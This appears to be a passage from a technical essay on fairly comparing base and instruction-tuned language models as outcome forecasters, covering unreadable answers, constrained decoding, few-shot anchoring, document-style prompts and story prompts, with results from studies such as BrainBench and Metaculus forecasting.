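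One harmless explanation for the increase is that which model wins is nearly random when a forecast rests on almost no probability or when both models predict badly. Such comparisons pull the ratio toward 1 to 1, so removing them reveals an existing difference.

The other explanation is selection. The headline figure covers only pairs in which both models can complete a JSON field, and these pairs may differ from the rest. A base model that does this reliably may have seen a lot of code, or many pages of questions and answers, during pretraining. It might then resemble its tuned partner more than most base models do, so the filter would understate the effect of tuning. The filter could equally remove pairs in which tuning made little difference, and so overstate the effect. The win counts can't show which of these happened, so the result may apply only to models that can handle the format.

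The mass filter can remove a pair because of its tuned model, not only because its base model is incapable. In the persuasion games, ten of the eleven tuned Gemma models put 7% or less of their probability on the decision tokens, and the filter removed all eleven Gemma pairs. Only 52 of the 120 pairs in these games passed.

An average can also hide failures within a model. An average mass of 80% may mean 80% on every decision, or full mass on four decisions in five and none on the fifth. If the failures cluster in one kind of case, such as late rounds with a long history, the forecasts for those cases are unreliable even though the model passes. Recording M for each decision would show such clusters.

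### Dropping, counting or filling in

The same problem is easier to see in written answers. In a hypothetical test of 100 two-option questions, the base model gives 60 readable answers, 45 of them correct, and the tuned model gives 98 readable answers, 69 of them correct.

| Treatment of unreadable answers | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 75% | 70% |
| Count them as wrong | 45% | 69% |
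| Give half a point for each | 65% | 70% |
| Worst case to best case | 45–85% | 69–71% |

The base model comes out ahead when answers that miss the format are dropped, but far behind when they are counted as wrong. If it misses the format mainly on long, complicated cases, dropping those answers leaves it with an easier test. Counting them as wrong mixes the ability to follow the format with the ability to predict outcomes. The base model's 45% score comes from giving readable answers 60% of the time and getting 75% of those right. That score matters to anyone who has to run the system as it stands, but it is a poor way to compare the models' knowledge.

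The bounds in the last row rest on as few assumptions as possible. Each question has one right answer, so the base model's 40 missing answers would have added between 0 and 40 correct ones, and the tuned model's two would have added between 0 and 2. The ranges overlap, so we can't tell from this test which model predicts better. To match the tuned model, the base model would need to get 24 to 26 of its 40 missing answers right, or 60% to 65%. This is plausible, since it got 75% right on the questions it did answer, but the unanswered questions may be harder. The width of each range equals the share of unreadable answers, so only a better prompt or a better way of reading the output will narrow it.

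Benchmarks of outcome prediction handle invalid answers differently. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had models predict the rest of a training run from its first fifth. They scored each model on its own valid answers, but restricted one test set to the 211 of 232 runs for which every model in the first round of testing had given a valid forecast. With a shared set, every model is tested on the same runs, although the remaining runs may be easier to predict.

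Other benchmarks replace a missing answer with a default forecast. *ForecastBench* (2024) uses 50% for questions built from datasets and the human crowd's forecast for questions taken from prediction markets. This does not affect the best models, which answer every question, but a base model that often failed would be scored on the crowd's forecast whenever it did not answer a market question.

*Forecast-Dojo* (2026) replaces an unusable forecast with equal probabilities for all outcomes, and counts the failures separately. This can give a model a better score for failing than for answering. The Brier score sums the squared differences between forecast and result across the possible outcomes, so lower is better. An equal split between two outcomes scores 0.5. A model that always gives its preferred outcome 80% and is right half the time scores 0.08 when right and 1.28 when wrong, an average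 of 0.68. An overconfident tuned model could therefore score worse than a base model that never produced a readable forecast.

*OracleProto* (2026) records whether software can read each answer and, for readable answers only, whether the answer is correct. This avoids committing to a single treatment, since readers can use the two rates to work out the scores under any treatment in the table.

### Different repairs for each model

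Researchers can also repair badly formatted answers, but the repair may favor one model. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models on mathematics and medical calculations. The base models wrote freely, and a small helper model, Qwen3-0.6B, extracted the first final answer from each output. It was told to ignore any further questions and answers, to handle outputs that ran on. The helper never saw the original question, so it had little chance to solve the problem itself. The tuned models instead had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, and software repaired missing or surplus brackets.

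Munjal and colleagues also sampled the two kinds of model differently. They counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. For base models, they started the attempts from different likely first tokens, which produces varied solutions. For tuned models, they drew 20 answers at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T before rescaling, so at 0.05 a token twice as likely as another becomes about a million times as likely, and most of the 20 answers will be nearly identical. This lack of variety can greatly lower the score. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem, at least one of 20 independent attempts will succeed about 99% of the time, while 20 copies of one attempt will succeed only 20% of the time.

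On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base version of Llama3-70B solved 91% without examples and the tuned version solved 58%. With eight worked examples, they solved 95% and 92%. The 33-point gap without examples might come from tuning, the JSON requirement or the variety of the attempts, and this design can't separate these causes. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they left applying the same sampling method to tuned models for future work. Their measure would be useless for a forecast with two possible outcomes, since a model that gave each answer once would be counted as solving every question.

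The choice of grader also affected the gap between base and tuned versions. On Math-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, the base version of Qwen3-14B led by 10.8 points under one automatic grader and by 0.8 under another. For Kimi-K2, the tuned version led by 0.4 points under the first grader and trailed by 0.4 under the second. Both graders rejected the answer "C" because the answer key put the letter in brackets.

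The medical results need even more caution because the scores for the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B are identical to two decimal places in six of the seven categories. Two different models are very unlikely to match this closely, so one row may be a copying error.

Extracting an answer with a helper model is harder when the output is a story about someone's future. Given "She nearly closed in March, but a year later she had hired two bakers", a helper that takes the first answer could wrongly record a closure. The comparison would be fairer if both models wrote freely, the same helper processed all the outputs without being told which model wrote them, and people checked a sample.

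### Forcing a valid answer

Constrained decoding prevents unreadable answers. At each step, the software gives zero probability to every token that could not lead to a valid answer, rescales the other probabilities and samples from the remaining tokens. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) found signs that most of the gain from instruction tuning might come from learning the output format, and then used constrained decoding to compare two tuned models more fairly.

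Constrained decoding can hide how little probability a model gives to the allowed answers. If those answers are single tokens, the method samples from their renormalised probabilities. In the bicycle example, it would write "accept" 80% of the time, and the written answers would not show that the allowed answers together had only 5% of the model's probability.

Longer answers add a second distortion. In an invented example, a base model continues a story about a shop, and the only valid endings are "closed" and "stayed open". The model gives "closed" a probability of 0.20 and "stayed" 0.30, but after "stayed" it gives "open" only 0.10, because phrases such as "stayed up all night" are more likely. "Stayed open" therefore has a probability of 0.03, so the shop's chance of survival, counting only the two valid endings, is 13% (0.03 / 0.23). Under constrained decoding, the model writes "stayed"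 60% of the time (0.30 / 0.50) and must then write "open", which raises the forecast chance of survival from 13% to 60%.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the general formula. If Mₜ is the total probability of the valid tokens at step t, constrained decoding produces a valid answer s with probability

q(s | x) = P(s | x) / Πₜ Mₜ.

For "stayed open" this is 0.03 / (0.50 × 0.10) = 0.6, and for "closed" it is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4. The method thus favors answers that begin plausibly and continue implausibly. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) gives an extreme case, in which an answer's share stays at one half even when the probability of its forced second token is lowered to 0.0001. Computing the likelihood of each complete answer and rescaling once at the end avoids this problem for a short list of outcomes, and gives the 13%.

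Requiring a format can also keep a model from working through the steps to an answer. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a model that had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply immediately in JSON answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it wrote an unconstrained draft before the JSON, it correctly answered 14. On GSM8K, drafting first raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 15% to 39%. Reddy and colleagues attribute such gains to the draft making the required format more probable, though working through the steps probably helps too.

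Drafts make it harder to get a forecast from token probabilities. After a draft that ends with the seller agreeing, the token "accept" will have a probability near one, even if half of all drafts would have ended in a refusal. To estimate the model's overall probability of acceptance, a researcher has to sample many drafts and count how many end with the seller agreeing.

The best evidence for constrained answers comes from predicting survey responses. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested eight readouts on ten tuned models, using a score from 0 to 1 for how well the predictions matched individual respondents. Forcing a choice in JSON raised the score, compared with reading first-token probabilities, by 0.15 for the 2016 US vote and by 0.24 and 0.22 for the 2017 and 2025 German elections. On a survey of social attitudes, the gain was not significant.

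Part of this gain arises because Ahnert and colleagues counted invalid answers as wrong, and the first-token readouts produced more of them. But restricting the first token to the allowed options, which should remove those invalid answers, raised the score for the US vote by only 0.08. The JSON format seems to have helped in other ways too, perhaps because it resembles tasks in the models' instruction tuning.

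Base models have had no such training, and Ahnert and colleagues did not test any, so the advantage may not carry over to them. A study that constrains both models in a pair should at least report M for each. If the tuned model puts 95% of its probability on valid answers and the base model puts 5%, the constraint barely changes the tuned model's forecast but discards most of the base model's distribution.

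## Worked examples in the prompt

A researcher can put solved examples before the question instead of constraining a base model's output. For example, the prompt might describe four shops that people opened on a chatbot's advice, with each description followed by the question "Was it still open a year later?" and the answer, "Yes" or "No". The shop to forecast comes last, followed by the same question. The pattern in the examples makes "Yes" and "No" likely next tokens. Researchers call a prompt with solved examples few-shot and one without them zero-shot.

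These examples show the form of the answer (one word, no explanation), the allowed answers and the task, which is to predict survival rather than to advise the owner. An instruction-tuned model can get all of this from a one-line instruction, so giving it to the base model removes a disadvantage without adding information about shops. But the examples also show how often each outcome occurred among the shops they describe. If three of the four shops closed, the prompt contains evidence that shops like these tend to close, which a tuned model given only the instruction lacks.

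*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) cites an experiment in which replacing the examples' answers with random ones barely hurt performance. The examples must have worked mainly by showing the allowed answers, the kind of input and the response format. Other research it cites found that models favor the answer that appears most often in the examples and the one that appears last. Either bias can change a forecast even if the model has learned nothing about shops.

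### How much examples repair

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, drew 100 answers to each of 22 requests that have many valid answers, and counted the distinct valid ones. Base models averaged 5.8 when given only a description of the task, 37.2 when given three examples and no description, and 44.2 when given both, so the examples conveyed the task to them far better than the description did. Tuned models averaged 11.7, 21.5 and 20.7 in the same three conditions. Their answers were mostly valid even without examples, but many were repeats.

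Worked examples can fix a base model's answers without fixing everything else a study needs. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) alter one step of a model's written reasoning, have the model continue from there and check whether its answer changes. They tested whether instruction tuning affects the result by running the base version of Gemma-2-9B on 50 questions from each of three sources, first without examples and then with three examples that included reasoning. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The tuned model's accuracy comes from the larger main experiment.

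| Questions | Base, no examples | Base, three examples | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50% | 76% | 87% |
| MMLU | 16% | 70% | 75% |
| BBH | 8% | 36% | 58% |

Three solved problems can't teach a model the answers to exam questions in dozens of subjects, so most of the 54-point rise on MMLU must reflect knowledge that the prompt without examples didn't elicit. The score with that prompt was lower than the 25% expected from guessing. (The paper's text puts the gains at 20 to 54 points, but its table gives 26 to 54.) With 50 questions per source, the standard error of the few-shot scores is 6 or 7 points. The remaining gap on MMLU could therefore be due to chance, but the 22-point gap on BBH probably isn't.

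The examples improved the form of the reasoning much less. The experiment needs at least three separate steps, and the base model never wrote them for GSM8K or MMLU, with or without examples. On BBH, the share of answers with enough steps rose from 0% to 22%. Jia and Mu dropped the comparison with the tuned model because the missing steps could have caused any difference. A study that asks a base model to play out someone's year month by month could likewise get readable final answers but unusable stories.

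Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, report that base models given examples in the prompt come close to tuned models, but only on some tasks. They instruction-tuned Llama-2-13B on 20,000 training samples from 37 tasks and tested it without examples. They tested the base model with and without examples. The scores below are percentages, averaged over three runs.

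| Task | In the tuning data? | Base, no examples | Base, examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | Related tasks only | 51 | 82 | 82 |
| SocialIQA | No | 37 | 64 | 61 |
| GSM8K | No | 1 | 58 | 51 |
| MNLI | Yes | 32 | 42 | 74 |
| SNLI | Yes | 34 | 37 | 81 |

Of these tasks, StoryCloze (choosing the right ending to a short story) and SocialIQA (answering questions about everyday social situations) are the closest to predicting consequences. On both, the base model with examples did about as well as the tuned model. On MNLI and SNLI, which involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, examples raised the base model's accuracy only slightly above the 33% expected by chance, while the tuned model had been trained on them. Bigoulaeva and colleagues therefore call a direct comparison of the scores unfair, and claim only that the two models' scores are correlated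 across tasks.

Their tuning also had no preference stage, so the tie on StoryCloze can't settle whether pleasing raters makes a model favor happy endings.

The source of the examples can also affect the base model's score. When Bigoulaeva and colleagues used a tuned model to write the examples, the base model scored 63 instead of 82 on StoryCloze and 54 instead of 64 on SocialIQA. In a study of optimism, cheerful examples written by a tuned model could also make the base model's predictions more optimistic.

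### Examples for one model or for both

*ListQA* compares base and tuned models to isolate the effect of training. It puts five examples in the base model's prompt, to show the format, and none in the tuned model's. The tuned model scored higher in all three pairs, by 16.0 to 9.1 out of 100 for Gemma 4 31B, 8.3 to 4.9 for Qwen 3.5 9B and 13.4 to 8.6 for Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B. The examples are unlikely to have given the base models useful knowledge, since one list of award nominees contains almost no information about another.

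It is less clear that the examples equalized understanding. The scoring software extracts items from the list before judging them, and base Qwen 3.5 9B mixed flat and nested items inconsistently in 34% of its answers, against 11% for the tuned version. Tuned Gemma 4 31B, on the other hand, gave fewer than the required three items in 29% of its answers, against 4% for the base version. Examples of longer lists might have helped. Both base and tuned models may therefore have lost points to format, and we can't tell from the scores which lost more.

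Which model gets worked examples can decide the result of a comparison. In the GSM8K scores that Munjal and colleagues report for the same base and tuned versions of Llama3-70B, the base model leads by 33 points when neither model gets examples and by 4 when both do. It leads by 37 points when only it gets examples, as in *ListQA*, and trails by about 1 when only the tuned model does.

Giving both models the same examples equalizes the information in the prompt, but the examples may still suit one model better. Sorensen and colleagues cite earlier work in which tuned models sometimes did better without examples, and *The Atomic Instruction Gap* found that examples only marginally reduced the number of answers outside the allowed set. Examples can also lower a base model's score. The base version of Qwen3-8B fell from 98% to 93% on GSM8K when Munjal and colleagues added them. A study can account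 for these effects by running both models with and without examples and reporting all four scores.

The objection to giving examples only to the base model is stronger when the models forecast outcomes. How four shops fared is evidence about a fifth, so the base model may predict better because its prompt contained more evidence. The researcher could add a sentence to the tuned model's instruction stating how the four shops fared. Both models would then have the same facts, each in a prompt it can follow, though they might weigh those facts differently.

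### Do tuned models learn less from examples?

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish between eliciting a skill that a model already has, such as arithmetic, and supplying new information that should change its prediction, such as a person's earlier survey answers when the model is predicting their next one. They call the ability to use such information *in-context steerability*, and built a collection of more than 90 tasks to train and test it.

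They compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, using whichever of three prompt layouts worked best for each tuned model. Tuning still lowered accuracy significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what preference training teaches. On eight ordinary tests of skill, by contrast, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

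One explanation that Sorensen and colleagues suggest is that tuning creates strong expectations, which examples then struggle to override. But they average each model's score over different numbers of examples, so a tuned model could score lower because it starts from a worse position, even if it learns just as much from each example. There is evidence of a worse start. Without any examples, the tuned models' probabilities were further from the target distribution in 20 of 21 comparisons. (The paper says this held on every task, but its table shows Llama doing better after tuning at predicting draws from an urn.)

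Overconfidence also explains part of the gap. When the models predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, tuned Gemma was right 40.4% of the time and base Gemma 42.1%. Their average losses, −log p(actual answer), differed much more, at 4.10 for the tuned model and 1.50 for the base model. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 1.7% and 22% for the actual answer. Since accuracy was so similar, the tuned model's main problem was probably that it put almost all its probability on one answer, even when that answer was wrong. Measuring how much each model improves with more examples would test learning more directly.

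### One, two or three good endings

Learning from examples helps when they come from the same source as the cases to predict. When a researcher picks the examples, learning from them can produce a false result. Suppose a study asks both models about 200 shops, 40% of which survived their first year, and puts four solved examples before each question. The researcher runs the test three times, with one, two or three survivors among the four example shops. These invented results show the mean forecast of survival and its signed bias in percentage points.

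| Examples that end well | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 35% (−5) | 60% (+20) |
| 2 of 4 | 50% (+10) | 64% (+24) |
| 3 of 4 | 65% (+25) | 68% (+28) |

A researcher who ran only the first version would call the base model realistic and the tuned one optimistic, while one who ran only the third would find both optimistic by almost the same amount. The base model looks realistic in the first row because the researcher picked three failures as examples.

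The shift in predictions measures this anchoring. If P₁ and P₃ are the mean forecasts after one and three good endings, then

anchoring = (P₃ − P₁) / (3/4 − 1/4).

A model that ignores the frequency in the examples scores 0, and one that copies it scores 1. Here the base model scores 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 and the tuned model 0.08 / 0.50 = 0.16.

In this study, the researcher set the number of good endings in the examples by hand, so it carries no information about the 200 shops, and any movement in the forecasts in response to it is error. Some movement would be reasonable if the example shops were a random sample. Suppose a forecaster's earlier knowledge is equivalent to having seen n shops, a share m of which survived. After g good endings in four examples, a standard Bayesian estimate of the survival rate is (n·m + g) / (n + 4), so each extra good ending adds 1 / (n + 4). The base model's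 forecast moves by 15 points per good ending, which implies that n is about 2.7, so everything it learned about shops in pretraining counts for less than three cases. The tuned model's forecast moves by 4 points, which implies that n is 21.

Copying the survival rate from the examples can even give a model a perfect score on signed bias. If 40% of shops survive in both the examples and the test set, a model that predicts 40% for every shop has zero signed bias, although it can't tell which shops will close. A ranking score reveals this problem because identical forecasts don't place any shop above another.

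*BiasICL* (2025) reports a similar experiment with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models were given a fixed number of solved cases in the prompt, then looked for malignant skin lesions or for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. They gave more positive diagnoses as the share of positive cases in the prompt rose, and the relationship was mostly close to linear. The exceptions were two X-ray results where every example was positive. This is a reason to test one, two and three good endings out of four, and to treat results with none or four with caution.

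Examples in the prompt can push a model away from the answer it already favors. In *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models, classified students' learning styles from their conversations with an AI system. With labeled examples in the prompt, GPT-4o identified 112 of 114 "sensing" learners and none of the 39 "intuitive" ones. It was correct for 73% of students overall but could barely tell the two groups apart. When the categories were active and reflective learners, the examples reversed the model's preference.

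Tuning may also change which answer a model leans toward. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* found that fine-tuning can do this in diffusion models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right. If ordinary language models behave similarly, the same examples could push a base model toward "Yes" and its tuned version toward "No".

### Controls for the examples

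A balanced set of examples, with two good endings and two bad, favors neither outcome but still pulls an anchored model toward 50%. This looks like optimism when 40% of shops survive, as in the middle row of the table, and would look like pessimism if 80% survived. Varying the number of good endings and reporting the anchoring score is therefore more informative than using a balanced set alone.

The order of the examples needs to be controlled separately, since models may favor the last answer in the prompt. Two examples with good outcomes and two with bad outcomes can appear in six orders. If the researcher runs all six, each kind of outcome comes last three times.

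A single set of examples can skew forecasts even when it is drawn at random. When 40% of shops survive, about 48% of random sets of four contain at most one survivor, and 18% contain at least three. With an anchoring score of 0.60, this variation alone gives the mean forecast a standard deviation of about 15 points. Averaging over 20 independent sets reduces it to about 3. Both models should get the same sets, so that neither gets a more favorable one.

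Examples from another domain, such as whether delayed trains arrived within the hour, can show the format without giving evidence about shops, again with "Yes" or "No" answers. If three examples of trains that arrived raise the forecasts for shops as much as three examples of shops that survived, the model is probably repeating the more common answer. The researcher can check by asking whether each shop had closed, so that "No" becomes the good outcome. If the forecasts follow the word "Yes" instead of the good outcome, the shift has little to do with optimism.

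*From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) shows that putting the correct answer under the same letter in every worked example can affect test scores. Its experiment used computer-science questions from MMLU, with five solved examples in each prompt. A comparison condition shuffled the options together with their correct answers. Repeating the letter significantly changed the accuracy of smaller models, and the effect persisted in larger ones.

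Shuffling the labels tests whether a model learns from the details of the examples. The researcher swaps the outcomes among the four shops, which keeps the number of good outcomes the same but breaks the link between each shop's description and its outcome. If the model still ranks new shops equally well, it wasn't relying on that link. Drawing new labels at random would be a worse control because it could also change how often each outcome appears. Shuffling works for one-word outcomes but not for examples written as stories, because the new ending may contradict earlier events. For example, a shop might lose all its customers in March and open a second branch in June.

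## Prompts written as documents

A base model can also predict an outcome without worked examples if the prompt is the opening of a document in which that outcome will appear. With a *document-style prompt*, the base model does what it was trained to do, which is continue a text. The prompt also avoids the anchoring that worked examples can cause, because it describes no other case. But the opening contains clues to who wrote the document, when and why, and these can change the forecast even when the facts stay the same.

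### One case, three documents

In an invented case, a tenant's heating fails and she asks a chatbot what to do. The chatbot advises her to withhold rent until the landlord repairs the heating, and she does. A researcher wants to predict whether the heating will be working a month later.

The prompt could be a housing charity's case log: "Case 412. Opened 3 November 2025. Tenant has had no heating since 20 October. On a chatbot's advice, she is withholding rent until the landlord repairs it. Follow-up, 3 December 2025. Heating working (yes/no):" A caseworker fills in the same form for every client. The dates are explicit, and the caseworker writes the last entry because the follow-up is due. The clients aren't typical tenants, because tenants with helpful landlords rarely need a charity. But once a case is open, the caseworker records the result whether or not the heating works.

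A news report might begin, "A tenant who stopped paying rent on a chatbot's advice". This opening implies that the author is a journalist writing after something newsworthy happened. A landlord sending a plumber the next day would not be newsworthy, so the sentence probably continues with a court case or an eviction. Without a dateline, the report could come from any year in which people ask chatbots for advice.

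An undated forum post might begin, "Update: I'm the one who stopped paying rent because a chatbot told me to." The author is the tenant herself, and she has come back to the forum because she has a result to share or needs more help. Tenants who forgot about the forum after their heating came back on wrote no update.

All three openings describe the same tenant and the same advice, and none states the ending, but a good predictor of text should continue them differently.

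### Predicting the results of neuroscience papers

The abstract of a scientific paper is convenient for this purpose because it usually gives the background and methods, which describe the experiment, before the results. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues used such abstracts to build BrainBench, which they introduced in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024).

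Neuroscientists wrote 200 test cases from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each case, they wrote a second version of the abstract, changing the results but keeping the background and methods. They might swap the roles of two brain regions or turn a decrease into an increase. The altered abstract had to remain coherent, so one change often required others later in the text.

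The models scored each version separately, after a short introduction that ended "Here is an abstract from a neuroscience publication:". The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. The 15 models averaged 81.4% accuracy. The 171 human experts chose between the same two versions and averaged 63.4%, or 66.2% when each case included only answers from the fifth of experts who rated their own expertise on it highest. These models are now old, and some had only 7 billion parameters.

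Luo and colleagues tested whether the models could identify the altered passages without the rest of the abstract. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing those passages, so they must have been using the background and methods as well. Accuracy also fell when the surrounding sentences came from other abstracts in the same subfield. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorized the abstracts.

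Chat and instruction-tuned versions did worse than their base models (t(5) = 5.4, p = .002). Five degrees of freedom imply only six pairs, but a gap this consistent is unlikely to be chance. Luo and colleagues suspect that training a model for conversation hinders scientific inference.

Another explanation is that the test suits base models. Pretraining prepares a model to score the text of an abstract, while instruction tuning teaches it to write replies. The researchers also applied instruction templates "where appropriate", so some tuned models may have scored the abstracts inside a chat template while the base models scored plain text.

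This explanation requires more than a general rise in the perplexity of abstracts. The two versions share most of their words, and if tuning raised the perplexity of both by the same proportion, the model's choice would stay the same. Tuning must have changed how probable one result was relative to the other. It might have added noise, or it might have favored results that raters would like, such as a treatment that works, which would be a real distortion of the forecast. Checking whether the tuned models' extra mistakes lean toward the more welcome result would help test for this distortion.

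Prompting the models to choose which abstract reports the real result, as well as comparing text likelihoods, would help separate the explanations. If tuning damages scientific inference, tuned models should also do worse than base models when prompted. If tuning only makes text likelihoods less informative, tuned models should do about as well or better. When Kauf and colleagues switched from likelihoods to prompting in their study of everyday events, the tuned version of Mistral went from trailing the base version to leading it, though neuroscience may differ.

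Luo and colleagues justify using likelihoods by citing research in which prompted answers were less reliable than probabilities. That is a good reason to use likelihoods for a base model, but a weaker reason to use only likelihoods for a tuned one, because Hu, Baumann and colleagues later got better predictions from tuned models' stated percentages.

Further training can also raise scores. Luo and colleagues trained the base version of Mistral-7B on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience publications, and its accuracy rose by 3%. This trained the model further to predict the kind of text in the test, so the gain is consistent with the idea that likelihood scores favor models whose training resembled the test.

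### Abstracts spelled backwards

A follow-up experiment helps clarify what success on BrainBench means. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch on twenty years of neuroscience papers, using three sizes from 124 million to 774 million parameters. They trained one set of models on the papers as written and another on the papers with the characters of each text in reverse order. They tested the second set on BrainBench reversed in the same way.

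The backward models scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant (F(1,2) = 2.77, p = .238), and a test with only three model sizes could easily miss a real difference. The smallest backward model matched the human experts and the largest beat them. Luo, Ramscar and Love conclude that language models are general pattern learners, and that their success is poor evidence that they process language as people do.

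Probability theory offers a reason for the similar scores. Let M be the methods, R₁ the real results and R₂ the altered ones. Since both versions contain the same methods, comparing the whole texts amounts to comparing the results given the methods:

P(M, R₁) / P(M, R₂) = P(R₁ | M) / P(R₂ | M).

A backward model reaches the same ratio by another route. It scores the results first and then how well the methods fit them:

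P(R₁) · P(M | R₁) / [P(R₂) · P(M | R₂)].

The two calculations agree when the probabilities are accurate. BrainBench therefore tests whether a model can recognize which finished text is coherent, without requiring it to predict the result from the experiment. The altered abstracts may also differ from the originals in their closing interpretation, which gives the model another passage to judge. A consequence simulator's task is harder because it must write the outcome itself, starting from the action.

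The backward models also had higher perplexity on the abstracts at every model size, but they were no less accurate. A tuned model's higher perplexity on a set of documents would therefore be poor evidence that it is worse at predicting the results in those documents.

### Stories set in the future

A document can also present the future as if it had already happened. *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories* (Pham and Cunningham, 2024) tested this with ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021. For the 2022 Academy Awards, a direct prompt listed the nominees and asked who was most likely to win. A story prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Research assistants ran each prompt 100 times. The table gives the share of ChatGPT-4's answers that named the actual winner.

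| Award | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best Picture | 2% | 18% |

Much of the gap comes from unusable answers. When asked directly about Best Actor, ChatGPT-4 gave several names 26% of the time and declined to predict in almost half of the trials. It gave a single name in 26 trials and was right in 19 of them, or 73%. With the story prompt, it named one actor in 97 trials and was right in all of them. Leaving out the unusable answers cuts the story prompt's lead from 78 points to 27.

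A hundred answers about one award also count as only one forecast, and the table covers five events. The most common answer under the story prompt was right for the four acting awards. With ChatGPT-3.5, the story prompt raised the share of correct answers for Best Actor from 17% to 80%, but for Best Supporting Actor the model named the wrong man 83% of the time. Because the story has to include a winner, the model gives a definite answer whether or not it has good grounds for one.

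The choice of narrator also affected accuracy. Neither model would forecast inflation or unemployment when asked directly. Pham and Cunningham then asked for a scene in which an unnamed economist tells students the monthly figures, and the results were mostly poor. When the speaker was Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, ChatGPT-4's range of answers included the true unemployment rate in every month. Its inflation figures were closer to consumers' expectations in a University of Michigan survey than to actual inflation. Mentioning Russia's invasion of Ukraine in the prompt made the inflation forecasts lower and less accurate.

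Pham and Cunningham suspect that stories get around restrictions that OpenAI placed on predictions, though they also consider that storytelling itself might help. If stories help mainly by avoiding refusals, they should help a base model much less, because it has had no training to refuse.

In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested the idea on far more events. The main set had 334 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and a second set had 130. Twelve tuned models received both kinds of prompt, with the same news articles in each. The direct prompt asked for a careful forecast. The story prompt asked for a film script, set after the question's deadline, in which two famous forecasters discuss what happened and what probability their models had given it.

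Lu took the median of five forecasts per question and scored it with a version of the Brier score that squares only the error in the probability of "yes". Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25 instead of 0.5.

| Model | Direct, main set | Story, main set | Direct, second set | Story, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.1352 | 0.1985 | 0.1375 | 0.1544 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.1542 | 0.1842 | 0.1575 | 0.1693 |
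| GPT-4o | 0.1883 | 0.1940 | 0.1765 | 0.2127 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.1798 | 0.2689 | 0.1840 | 0.2676 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.1923 | 0.1871 | 0.1929 | 0.1898 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.2066 | 0.2178 | 0.2145 | 0.1792 |

Direct prompts did better for 11 of the 12 models on the main set and for 10 on the second. Some differences are smaller than the standard errors, which are mostly between 0.01 and 0.02, but DeepSeek-V3's loss of about 0.09 is not.

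But the prompts differed in more than their framing. The direct prompt asked the model to consider how often similar events occur and to weigh arguments on both sides, while the script had to be under 150 words. For a model such as GPT-4.1, which reasons only in its visible reply, this limit removes most of the reasoning. The limit is a less convincing explanation for o3, which reasons before it replies. The script's forecasters also had to be infallible, giving a probability above 50% to whatever had happened in the story.

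Stories have a more general handicap as forecasts, because each one has a single ending. Suppose an event has probability p, and a model ends its stories with the event exactly that often. Stating p earns an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), but treating one story's ending as a forecast of 0% or 100% earns 2p(1 − p). Averaging n independent stories gives

p(1 − p)(1 + 1/n).

For p = 0.7, these scores are 0.21 for the stated probability, 0.42 for one story and 0.25 for five, although the model's underlying probability is the same in each case. Lu's scripts contained percentages, so this penalty applies only to the extent that a script's percentage depended on its ending.

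The same paper compares o3's score of 0.1352, an average over questions, with the human experts' median score of 0.0225. The experts' average was 0.1573 on 157 of the questions and 0.1222 on 41 questions from the second set. The experts' and models' averages cover different questions, so they can't show who forecasts better, but they don't support the large lead that the paper reports for the experts.

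The two studies of stories may conflict less than they seem to. Stories helped most where ChatGPT would not give a usable direct answer, and the models Lu tested almost always gave one. Both studies tested only tuned models, which were told to write fiction. A base model would instead get the first lines of the scene, and neither study shows how well it would forecast from them.

### What people write down

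Text is a skewed record of events because people seldom write down the ordinary. Researchers call this *reporting bias*. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects it to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that people in conversation don't state what their listeners already know. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats an example from earlier work, in which the news mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, even though motorcycle crashes may be more common.

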